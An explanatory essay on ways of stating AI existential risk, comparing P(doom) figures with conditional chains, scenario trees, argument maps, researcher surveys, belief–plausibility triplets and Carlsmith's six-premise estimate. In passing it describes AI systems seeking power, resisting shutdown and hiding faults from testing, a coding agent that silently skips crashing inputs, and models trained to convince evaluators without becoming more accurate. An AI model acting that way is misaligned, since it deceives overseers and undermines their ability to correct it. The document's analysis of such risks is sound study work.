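# Argument maps and single probabilities as ways to communicate AI risk

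## Two ways of stating the risk from AI

Researchers, company leaders, forecasters and campaigners disagree about whether advanced AI could lead to a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Some state their view as a single number, such as a 10% chance, which is quick to give and easy to compare with other people's. Others set out their view in parts, as a series of claims with a probability for each, a tree of possible futures, a diagram of arguments, or a list of the questions on which their answer depends. This takes longer, but its defenders hope it makes disagreements easier to find and settle.

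The risk is of an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. Studies word this differently. A large survey of AI researchers asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and Kauk (2026) later put the same question to 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes: the death of every human being, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of meaningful influence over the long-term future, which could happen while people stay alive and prosperous. Someone who counts only extinction may give a lower number than someone who counts all three, even if they expect the same future.

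No record of past cases can supply the probability. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk of a crash because they have data on many similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor use both comparisons to argue that AI has no comparable past events and no physical model to extrapolate from. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on the post *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* objected to this kind of argument, saying that the inhabitants of a planet no meteor had ever struck could still work out from physics what a moon-sized one would do. The post's author agreed about the meteor but replied that everyone accepts the mechanism in that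 case, while people dispute the mechanism in the case of AI. That seems to describe the debate accurately, whether or not an ideal reasoner could work out the probability. Estimates of the risk are therefore degrees of belief, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for arriving at them.

### Numbers, chains, trees and maps

A *headline probability* gives one number for the whole risk without describing its parts, as in "I put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%." People discussing AI often call it P(doom).

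A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. For example, someone might say, "If AI systems come to outperform people at all work, the chance of catastrophe is 20%." The speaker may think the assumption is unlikely. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) treats conditioning as taking in new information, so 20% is the probability the speaker should assign to catastrophe after learning only that the assumption has come true.

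A *conditional chain* is a list of claims, each given a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold. The speaker multiplies these probabilities to get the chance that all the claims are true. For example, a speaker might give a 50% chance that powerful AI arrives, a 40% chance that it escapes human control if it does arrive, and a 50% chance that catastrophe follows if both happen, which makes a 10% chance of all three. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) cites the Drake equation as the most famous chain in the study of life beyond Earth. Its factors include the share of planets that host life and the share of those planets that eventually release detectable signs of it.

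A *scenario tree* is a diagram that splits the future into mutually exclusive branches, each with a probability: "No powerful AI, 50%; powerful AI under human control, 30%; powerful AI out of control, 20%." The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so the person drawing the tree must also say how things might go well.

An *argument map* is a diagram showing which claims support or oppose others. For example, "developers can switch off a faulty system" opposes "AI will escape human control", and "a capable system can copy itself elsewhere" opposes the claim about the switch. It needs no numbers. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract something close to argument maps from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Part of the case they extracted from Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the dangers are overstated, is that people will have their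 own AI assistants, which will block persuasive attacks by other AI systems much as a spam filter blocks spam. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers lasting control impossible, argued that a guarantee of safety would require hugely complex software that stays free of bugs for a century or more. He left unstated a premise the argument needs, that nobody has ever built such software. About three quarters of the 1,943 conclusions in the collection likewise rested on at least one unstated premise.

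A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main issue. For example, someone might lower their estimate of the risk from 30% to 5% if they learned that developers could always switch off a faulty system. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) give the case of a coding agent that skips every input on which its program crashes in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*. Whether the skipped inputs matter is a crux for the researcher who must decide whether to accept the code. Reber and colleagues look for cruxes where separate forecasts disagree, which rules out some important questions. An airline's cash reserves may well decide whether it goes bankrupt, but if every forecaster assumes the same reserves, the reserves cannot explain why the forecasts differ. Studies of forecasting usually also require that someone can check the answer to a crux by a set date.

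### The chain rule

Every conditional chain relies on one rule of probability:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), and P(C given A and B) is P(A and B and C) divided by P(A and B). When these fractions are substituted into the right-hand side, everything cancels except P(A and B and C). P(A) and P(A and B) must be greater than zero, because the fractions divide by them.

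Counting gives the same result. Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, powerful AI arrives in 500 in the chain above. It escapes control in 40% of those, or 200, and causes a catastrophe in half of those 200, which leaves 100, or 10% of the original 1,000. The events don't have to be independent for this to work. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* points out that the rule holds for degrees of belief as well as for frequencies, so it also covers opinions about a future that will happen only once.

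A chain can mislead if its inputs are badly chosen. Suppose that AI also causes a catastrophe in 20 of the other 800 futures, say through deliberate misuse by people who have it fully under control. The overall probability of catastrophe is then 120 in 1,000, or 12%. Someone who mistakenly puts this 12% in the last place of the chain, instead of the 50% that applies once AI has arrived and escaped, gets 50% × 40% × 12% = 2.4%, about a quarter of the right answer for that route. The right answer, 10%, still leaves out the 20 futures that reached catastrophe another way. Critics charge that chains understate the risk of AI in practice, but they object to the numbers people put in and the routes they leave out, not to the multiplication rule, which is a theorem.

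### Ann and Ben

Two imaginary people, Ann and Ben, are thinking about the same period of time. Ann thinks that powerful AI has a 20% chance of arriving and that, if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 50%. Ben thinks that it has a 50% chance of arriving and that the chance of catastrophe is then 20%. Both assume that without powerful AI there can be no AI catastrophe. So:

- Ann: 20% × 50% = 10%
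- Ben: 50% × 20% = 10%

Ask them for a headline probability and they agree perfectly. Now powerful AI arrives. Ann should move to 50% and Ben to 20%, and neither has changed their mind about anything except whether it would arrive. They disagreed all along, about how soon AI would come and about how dangerous it would be, and the two disagreements happened to cancel out. (If the AI arrives in a way that tells them more, for instance by obeying every order to shut down, they should adjust further from there.)

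Headline numbers can also exaggerate a disagreement. Suppose Carol thinks powerful AI has an 80% chance of arriving and, like Ann, puts the danger at 50% if it does. She reports 40%, four times Ann's figure. But they disagree only about the pace of technical progress, and would agree about the danger if powerful AI arrived.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, work out a fuller version of the same point. Their scenario tree has four forks. Transformative AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than people, either arrives in the period or does not (p₁ is the chance that it does). It then either takes over the most important decisions, with no way for people to interfere, or does not (p₂). If it takes over, its goals may conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃). If they do not, it may still fail to correct them when circumstances change (p₄).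 Two routes end in catastrophe, so the tree gives a sum of two chains:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The table uses three sets of inputs that Growiec and Prettner made up for illustration. The last two columns apply the same formula, first assuming that arrival has happened and then that takeover has too.

| View | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Risk now | Risk once AI arrives | Risk once AI takes over |
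|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds on everything | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 38% | 75% |
| AI is certain, takeover unlikely | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 65% |
| AI is certain, takeover likely but mostly benign | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 19% |

Today the three views give similar probabilities. The arrival of transformative AI would double the first and leave the other two unchanged. A takeover would then bring the first two close together again, at 75% and 65%, while a person with the third view would see little cause for alarm. A policymaker who knew only the three current probabilities could not predict these changes, and would not know which of the three people to ask for better shutdown procedures and which for slower development.

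### How to judge each form

Ann and Ben's case suggests a first test for any way of stating the risk, which is whether two people can use it to see where they differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces disagreement over loss of control to differing views on what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. A chain or a map can show each of these separately, but it may still not match how one of the two people reasons. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025), a forecaster's account of drawing out people's reasoning, gives the example of someone who thinks in terms of general institutional competence talking to someone who judges a government's ability crisis by crisis. Two questions that look the same to the first person are both essential to the second. Molly suggests that each make forecasts on the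 other's tree.

Breaking a probability into parts also doesn't show how much evidence supports each part. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes that experts divide their confidence among evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. An expert with 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance would state a probability of 25%. So would an expert with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, because the ratio of evidence for to evidence against is the same.

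The next test is whether the form tells people what evidence should change their minds. Evidence favours one theory over another only to the extent that it was more probable under the first. Another year without a catastrophe is about as probable if AI is safe as it is if disaster comes suddenly and late, so by itself it should move hardly anyone from one view to the other. *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* adds that the same news can push two people further apart. If a new model finds many unknown flaws in software, one person may see a better weapon for attackers and another a better tool for defenders. The post's remedy is for both sides to agree beforehand on warning signs that they would interpret the same way. Cruxes with checkable answers are an attempt to do this.

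Only a study of actual people can show whether they then change their views. Stated cruxes need checking too. Reber and colleagues asked language models to name the cruxes of a decision in advance. The models' lists were worse than a random shuffle at identifying the questions on which their forecasts later diverged. People may be better at naming their own cruxes, but it would be rash to assume so.

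A change in belief is not enough, because people can change their minds for bad reasons. *Updating on evidence* means changing a belief in the direction, and by roughly the amount, that the evidence warrants. Ann does this if she goes from 10% to 50% when powerful AI arrives, as her earlier probabilities imply she should. *Being persuaded* means only that someone else's words changed the belief. If Ann goes to 50% after a gripping talk that contained nothing she did not already know, she has been persuaded, and an equally gripping talk on the other side might have taken her to 2%. Persuasion can involve updating on evidence, since a good argument may draw attention to a fact or an implication that someone had missed. It can also happen without any such updating. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing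 human evaluators that they were right, without making their answers more accurate.

An in-between case matters for chains and trees. In an example from Molly, an expert starts with a 10% estimate, considers one related question, and ends up at 13%. If the expert gives that question a 20% chance of a "yes", and puts the risk at 45% after a "yes" and 5% after a "no", the total is 20% × 45% + 80% × 5% = 13%. The estimate changes because the expert makes their own opinions consistent with each other, without receiving news or being persuaded by anyone else.

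A single probability can be tested for accuracy or, failing that, coherence. Its accuracy mostly can't be checked. Nobody will be around to score a forecast of extinction that comes true, and a good record on other questions is limited evidence of accuracy on this one. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A track record therefore cannot show whether someone who says 1% should have said one in a million. Coherence is easier to check. If Ann kept her 20% and her 50% but gave a headline figure of 5%, at least one of her three numbers would have to change. But coherence is a weak test, because Ann and Ben are both coherent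 and they cannot both be right about how dangerous powerful AI is.

The last question is whether a lay audience can use the form. A single figure such as "10%" is easier to remember and repeat than six conditional probabilities, but it is also easy to misread. Lohn describes a die with three faces hidden and three showing, one with a star and two blank. Judging by the visible faces, the chance of rolling a star is one in three. The evidence guarantees only a one-in-six chance, but the true chance could be as high as four in six. A listener who hears one of these figures without an explanation may easily take it for another. Koçak and colleagues think argument maps may help bystanders who have not yet made up their minds, even where they do not help the people arguing.

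## The single number known as P(doom)

In September 2026, a single probability for AI catastrophe reached an audience far outside the field. Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, a leading AI company, and accused the frontier AI labs of gambling with people's lives. Coxon's post on X drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

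News reports list this number alongside those of other well-known people. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* cited Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, who thought the chance of extinction was at least 10% and called that "ridiculously high". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected several more. The table gives each figure with the outcome and deadline stated in the reports.

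| Person | Figure | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | ten years |
| Neel Nanda, DeepMind | at least 10% | human extinction | none |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | human extinction | none |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none |
| Elon Musk, entrepreneur | around 20% | "doom" | none |
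| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom" | none |

Only Hubinger's figure has a deadline, and Amodei's "really, really badly" could include futures in which billions of people survive. *The AI Risk Spectrum* has a longer list, based partly on Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI, which runs from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy's figure is also quoted as 99.99%, which looks almost the same but reduces humanity's chance of avoiding doom from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

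Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability, including himself, is making "a wild guess" and reporting a gut feeling, as Axios noted. According to Axios, people inside AI laboratories can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside treat it as a risk estimate and compare it with the risks they accept from aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, and nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

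The public argument then moved to Hubinger's motives. The post came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people treated it as either a blunder or an attempt to market the company through fear. A probability stated without its reasoning may invite speculation about motives because it gives critics no premise to dispute.

*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, warning the public of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This wording is vaguer than the 46% beside Christiano's name in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. But Christiano also said that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment (methods for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), they will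 probably lose control of it for good, and that most people could then die. Even without numbers for these conditional steps, a reader who disagrees can say whether they expect better alignment in time or doubt that loss of control would kill anyone.

### Surveys of researchers

The people in such lists are famous or outspoken, so their numbers cannot show what the field as a whole thinks. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at major AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted responded. The survey included the question about extinction or severe disempowerment that Kauk later put to language models. Among the 1,321 researchers who received this wording, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

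The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Five people who answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% would produce almost exactly the same pair of figures, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, even though all five disagree and only one of them believes 5%.

Press coverage of the survey tended to hide the disagreement among researchers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines saying that researchers "think" there is a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The survey question also covered disempowerment, which people could survive, and the researchers did not share a single opinion. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 5% figure also did not separate optimists from pessimists. About two thirds of respondents thought good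 outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

Some critics suspected that worried researchers were more eager to take part. In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. Even if the 5% who didn't finish were the least worried people, and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the question about extinction, the true median would be at the 45th percentile of the recorded answers. The answer there is 5%, the same as the recorded median. Researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

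That last result is good evidence against the charge of bias, but it raises some doubt about what the number means. If people who can barely remember considering the subject give the same median as everyone else, 5% may partly be what a careful person writes down for "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". AI Impacts discusses the related worry that respondents with little practice in probability might write 5% when 0.01% or even 0.000001% would express their view better. It says the figures refute the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried, but treats them as rough estimates that call for further analysis.

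AI Impacts has since published results from a further survey round in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers answered in 2024, so these results cannot show how opinion has changed since then. In a more recent survey, which Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Someone could favour this with a P(doom) of 2% or of 80%, so the result does not indicate the researchers' own estimates.

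### How the question changes the answer

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. Adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean from 16.2% to 14.4% and left the median at 5%. A fall makes sense, because the time limit excludes later catastrophes. The third version, about catastrophe from human inability to control advanced AI, had a median of 10%, even though this is only one kind of AI catastrophe and so can't be more probable than AI catastrophe in general. Different people answered each version, and because respondents favour round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Still, naming a vivid cause may well have made the danger easier to imagine.

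Deadlines matter more than they seem to. Hubinger's 10% for a decade looks like twice the researchers' 5% for a century. If the risk were the same in every decade, a 10% risk per decade would add up over ten decades to

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

and a 5% risk over the century would mean only about 0.5% per decade. On that assumption Hubinger's estimate is some twenty times as high as the median researcher's. But the danger may be concentrated in the few years when people first build superintelligence. Someone who expects those years to fall within the next decade could give nearly the same figure for ten years as for a hundred.

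Any estimate with a deadline also depends on when the speaker expects powerful AI, and answers to that question can shift with its wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns of strong framing effects in expert surveys. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about the full automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two milestones are not identical, but it is hard to see why they should be 69 years apart.

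The format of the answer has effects of its own. In the 2016 round, which AI Impacts and its collaborators described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI. The medians were:

| Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% |

The medians add up to 80% because each column's median was taken separately, although each person's answers had to add up to 100%. No respondent could have given this set of probabilities, so the row does not represent the view of a typical researcher.

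Other questions offer ranges. The 2016 researchers rated the argument for an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) on a scale whose lowest option was 0–20%, so someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would give the same answer as someone who thinks it is one in six. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the use of ranges as one of several possible reasons why an audience at Harvard gave much higher estimates than the 2023 researchers.

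Researchers can also study concerns about AI without asking for a probability. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 4,260 AI researchers gave in summer 2024. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%, followed by misuse and misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as fortune-tellers, hides their uncertainty and leaves them no way to describe the risk in other terms.

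The 3% and the 5% don't contradict each other. A researcher can put extinction at 5% and worry more about fake news, which is already here. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because worries about "alignment and control" went into a separate category with another 4%. Most people invited to either survey didn't respond. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who opened their survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, which matches the number whose answers the team analysed. AI Impacts' own rate in 2023 was 15%. The open question better shows what is on researchers' minds, but a policymaker can't learn from it whether those who left extinction out consider it impossible or merely less pressing.

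### Objections to asking for P(doom)

Some of the harshest critics of P(doom) take the risk very seriously. Their most common complaint is that "doom" has no agreed definition. Someone who expects AI to kill nearly everyone but keep a few thousand people alive for study can truthfully report a P(doom) near zero if they count only extinction as doom. Someone who puts extinction at 15% and an AI takeover at 40% has to guess which of these a stranger is asking about.

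Defenders answer that people can define what they mean by P(doom), and that "I'm worried about AI" is no clearer. Critics reply that everyone can tell "worried" is vague, but 40% sounds exact, so two people may never notice that they mean different things by it.

Another complaint is that the number ignores what people decide to do. Take Dev, who thinks there is an 80% chance that governments will slow AI development down. Dev puts the risk at 5% if they do and at 80% if they don't:

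80% × 5% + 20% × 80% = 20%

Eva also says 20%, but thinks the danger is the same whether or not governments act, so she has no reason to campaign for a slowdown, while Dev has a very strong one. Stating Dev's estimate could also make it wrong. If listeners find 20% reassuring and stop pressing their governments, the chance of a slowdown might drop to 40%, and Dev would then have to put the risk at 40% × 5% + 60% × 80% = 50%.

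One reply is that hardly anyone can change the outcome by much, so a private citizen may forecast what governments will do as they would forecast the weather. That seems right for most individuals, but less so for the head of an AI company, or for millions of people who hear the same forecast and draw the same conclusion. A partial remedy is to give two numbers, one for the risk if companies build superintelligence soon with today's methods and one for the overall risk. Sceptics point out that developers will have new methods by the time they build superintelligence, and that people will quote the higher, conditional figure as though it were the forecast.

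Ann and Ben gave the same probability despite having opposite expectations. People can also give very different probabilities while agreeing about new evidence, because P(doom) combines what a person has learned with where they started. Suppose one person begins at 96%, which is odds of 24 to 1 in favour of catastrophe, and another at 4%, or 1 to 24. Both read about a new safety technique and judge its results eight times as likely in a world that survives as in one that does not, so each divides their odds of catastrophe by eight. The first person arrives at 3 to 1, or 75%, and the second at 1 to 192, or about 0.5%. Someone who hears only these final probabilities cannot tell that the two agree about the new evidence.

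Averages of public estimates can also count some opinions more than once, because people who discuss P(doom) constantly hear one another's numbers. If one expert thinks 2% and another independently thinks 20%, their average is 11%. But if the second expert hears the first and moves halfway, to 11%, the average falls to 6.5%, because the first expert's opinion now affects both estimates.

Another objection to P(doom) is that a very high or very low number can mark someone as a member of a group, and some people use the number to decide whom to ignore.

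Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, thinks exchanging such numbers is unhelpful, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his P(doom) as over 95%. He would rather ask people for the smallest policy they think both necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Their answers would show something about what they think causes the danger. Someone who proposes a treaty to cap computing power, for example, has a different picture of it from someone who proposes better testing. But the question can be hard to answer, because several policies might each be sufficient, in which case none is necessary, and most would reduce the risk without removing it. Respondents must also decide whether they are advising a company, a government or the United Nations.

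### What a rough number can do

Liron Shapira, who hosts the debate show *Doom Debates* and asks guests for their P(doom), accepts part of this criticism. He would agree that arguing over 30% or 70% wastes time if everyone's answer lay between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests fall outside that range or dispute the idea of giving a probability. He recalls a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball that became much clearer once Tegmark answered over 90% and Ball under 0.1%. In his view, most of their disagreement about policy followed from that gap. He thinks the question may yield only about one bit of information, equivalent to a single yes or no, but an important one to have at the start.

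Asking for a number can also reveal an opinion that researchers hide out of politeness. Those who privately expect disaster may seem cheerful, and when asked how large the risk is, they may say "high", as a climate scientist would about warming. Giving a percentage makes it harder to leave the listener with the wrong impression.

This defence works for rough comparisons. An interviewer who hears 0.1% from one person and 90% from another learns that they differ enormously and that the next questions should find out why. The defence doesn't justify comparing Hinton's 10–20% with Musk's 20%. Even for Tegmark and Ball, the numbers help little until someone asks whether they disagree about when AI will arrive, what it will do or how people will respond. An interviewer with another hour of airtime can ask this, but a headline usually has no room for it.

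### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, wants to keep the number and add to it. Probability works well for randomness, such as which face of a die will land upward. Lohn thinks it works badly for ignorance, such as not knowing what the faces show, and that most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance.

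For the die with three hidden faces, Lohn calls the guaranteed 1/6 the *belief* in a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it. The upper limit of 4/6 is its *plausibility*, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. Beliefs in "star" and "no star" don't have to add up to one, as ordinary probabilities do. Here the belief in a star is 1/6, the belief in a blank is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is ignorance.

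Lohn writes an expert's confidence as a triplet [C, N, I], for catastrophe, no catastrophe and ignorance, which add up to one. Belief is C, and plausibility is C + I. The probability leaves ignorance out:

p = C / (C + N)

For the die this is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3.

Lohn applies this to the 0.1% and 25% that sceptical and concerned forecasters gave in an earlier study. The estimates are 250 times apart, yet both could come from people with the same belief in catastrophe:

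- Sceptic: [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], so p = 0.0005 / 0.5 = 0.1%
- Concerned: [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], so p = 0.0005 / 0.002 = 25%

Both the sceptic and the concerned forecaster see very little evidence that catastrophe will happen. The sceptic has a great deal of evidence that it won't, while the concerned forecaster has hardly any and admits to knowing almost nothing. If these triplets were right, the two should debate the evidence for safety rather than the evidence for catastrophe. But Lohn offers them only as a mathematical possibility, and the reasons the real groups gave suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe.

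The table compares the formula with another reasonable way to get a probability, which is to divide the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, so that p = C + I/2. The comparison helps show how much of the 250-fold gap comes from the triplets and how much from the formula. The last row is one of Lohn's readings of an expert who says "20%", with the remaining 80% treated as ignorance.

| Case | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | C / (C + N) | Ignorance split evenly |
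|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% | 42% |
| Sceptic | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% | 25.05% |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% | 49.95% |
| "20%", rest unknown | [0.2, 0, 0.8] | 20% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Splitting the ignorance evenly raises the sceptic's probability from 0.1% to 25%, doubles the concerned forecaster's to almost 50%, and shrinks the gap between them from 250-fold to twofold. The large gap therefore depends on the conversion rule. Lohn's rule in effect assumes that the unknown evidence would divide in the same proportions as the known evidence. That may be reasonable for a die with half its faces showing, but for the concerned forecaster it means extrapolating from 0.2% of the evidence to all of it.

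The rule gives a strange result in the last row, where an expert with a little evidence for catastrophe and none against gets a probability of 100%. An expert with no evidence either way gets zero divided by zero. Lohn's answer to the 100% is that people often say "probability" when they mean belief, as the first expert would by giving a probability of 20%. But then nobody can turn a published P(doom) into a triplet without asking what the speaker meant.

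When someone combines several experts' probabilities of catastrophe, the result depends heavily on what each expert meant by the remainder. Lohn takes two independent experts who say 15% and 20%. If the remainder is ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe. The combined belief then falls short of one only by the weight on both being ignorant, which gives 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%, higher than either expert's own figure. If the remainder is instead certainty that no catastrophe will occur, the experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with weight 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and the remaining 0.29 is conflict. Two standard methods treat this conflict differently. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest, for a belief of 0.03 / 0.71 = 4.2%. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, for a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

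Both rules assume that the experts bring independent evidence. When two people have read the same papers, their evidence isn't independent, and Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging. Lohn concedes that the choice of method can produce odd and even paradoxical results, and calls this an important shortcoming.

The proposal also doesn't make the inputs more reliable. Asking for the strength of evidence is still, in Lohn's words, an attempt to "quantify the unknowable", and analysts have had far more practice with probabilities. Lay audiences could also misread the results. The concerned forecaster's plausibility of 99.85% means only that hardly anything rules out catastrophe, but in a headline it would look like near-certain doom. Lohn expects that high ignorance may produce alarmingly large plausibilities and thinks they could motivate stronger policy.

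Lohn wants policymakers who hear a probability to ask how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. When the proposal appeared in May 2026, Lohn had not seen anyone explore belief and plausibility for AI risk. Every triplet in the proposal is invented or inferred from a single probability. No one knows whether real experts could provide all three numbers, or whether they would give similar ones if asked again a month later.

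## Carlsmith's six-premise estimate

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) splits one route to catastrophe into six premises and multiplies their probabilities to reach about 5% by 2070. Carlsmith was then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He later explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that its AI team wanted a thoughtful reader who didn't trust the staff to be able either to be persuaded by their views or to tell them where they were going wrong. A dozen invited reviewers and a team of forecasters have since given their own probabilities for the premises, which makes the estimate an unusually good example of what people learn from comparing their answers step by step.

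### Power-seeking AI

Carlsmith uses *power* to mean roughly whatever helps agents with many different objectives to achieve them, such as money, computing capacity or influence over people. An AI system with almost any goal could use more power, so it might try to gain some, or to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody intended this. A capable system that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to contain but isn't trying to spread. Other faulty AI systems can do harm too, but only with the power they already have, and they won't resist correction. Carlsmith therefore thinks power-seeking is the most likely way for unintended AI behaviour to end in existential catastrophe.

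The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls *APS systems*. They are advanced, meaning that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They plan, using a model of the world to choose actions that serve an objective. They are also strategically aware, meaning that their model covers what would happen if they gained or lost power over people. The Go-playing program AlphaGo plans, but it isn't strategically aware because it models only the game.

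The estimate leaves out catastrophes caused by people who misuse obedient AI or by AI systems that do not seek power.

### The premises and their product

All six premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The short names are the ones the forecasters later used.

1. *Timelines, 65%.* It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. Carlsmith based this on a personal forecast of AI progress and encouraged readers to substitute their own.
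2. *Incentives, 80%.* Developers have strong reasons to build them, because planning and strategic awareness help with many tasks. Most of the remaining 20% covers futures in which other kinds of AI, such as collections of specialised systems, can do the same work.
3. *Alignment difficulty, 40%.* It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but which still look attractive enough to deploy. Developers select today's systems by their behaviour and don't directly control their objectives. On the other hand, training heavily against visible power-seeking might go a long way, and ordinary testing should catch many problems unless the system hides them.
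4. *High-impact failures, 65%.* Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith expects *warning shots*, meaning smaller failures that alert people to the danger, but doubts that every developer will be careful enough to heed them.
5. *Disempowerment, 40%.* The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. A trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, and people might still regain control after a disaster of that size.
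6. *Catastrophe, 95%.* Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe. Someone could deny this if they expected the AI systems to create a good future anyway.

The table multiplies the premises one at a time.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% |
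| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds this to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even if the incentives were weak.

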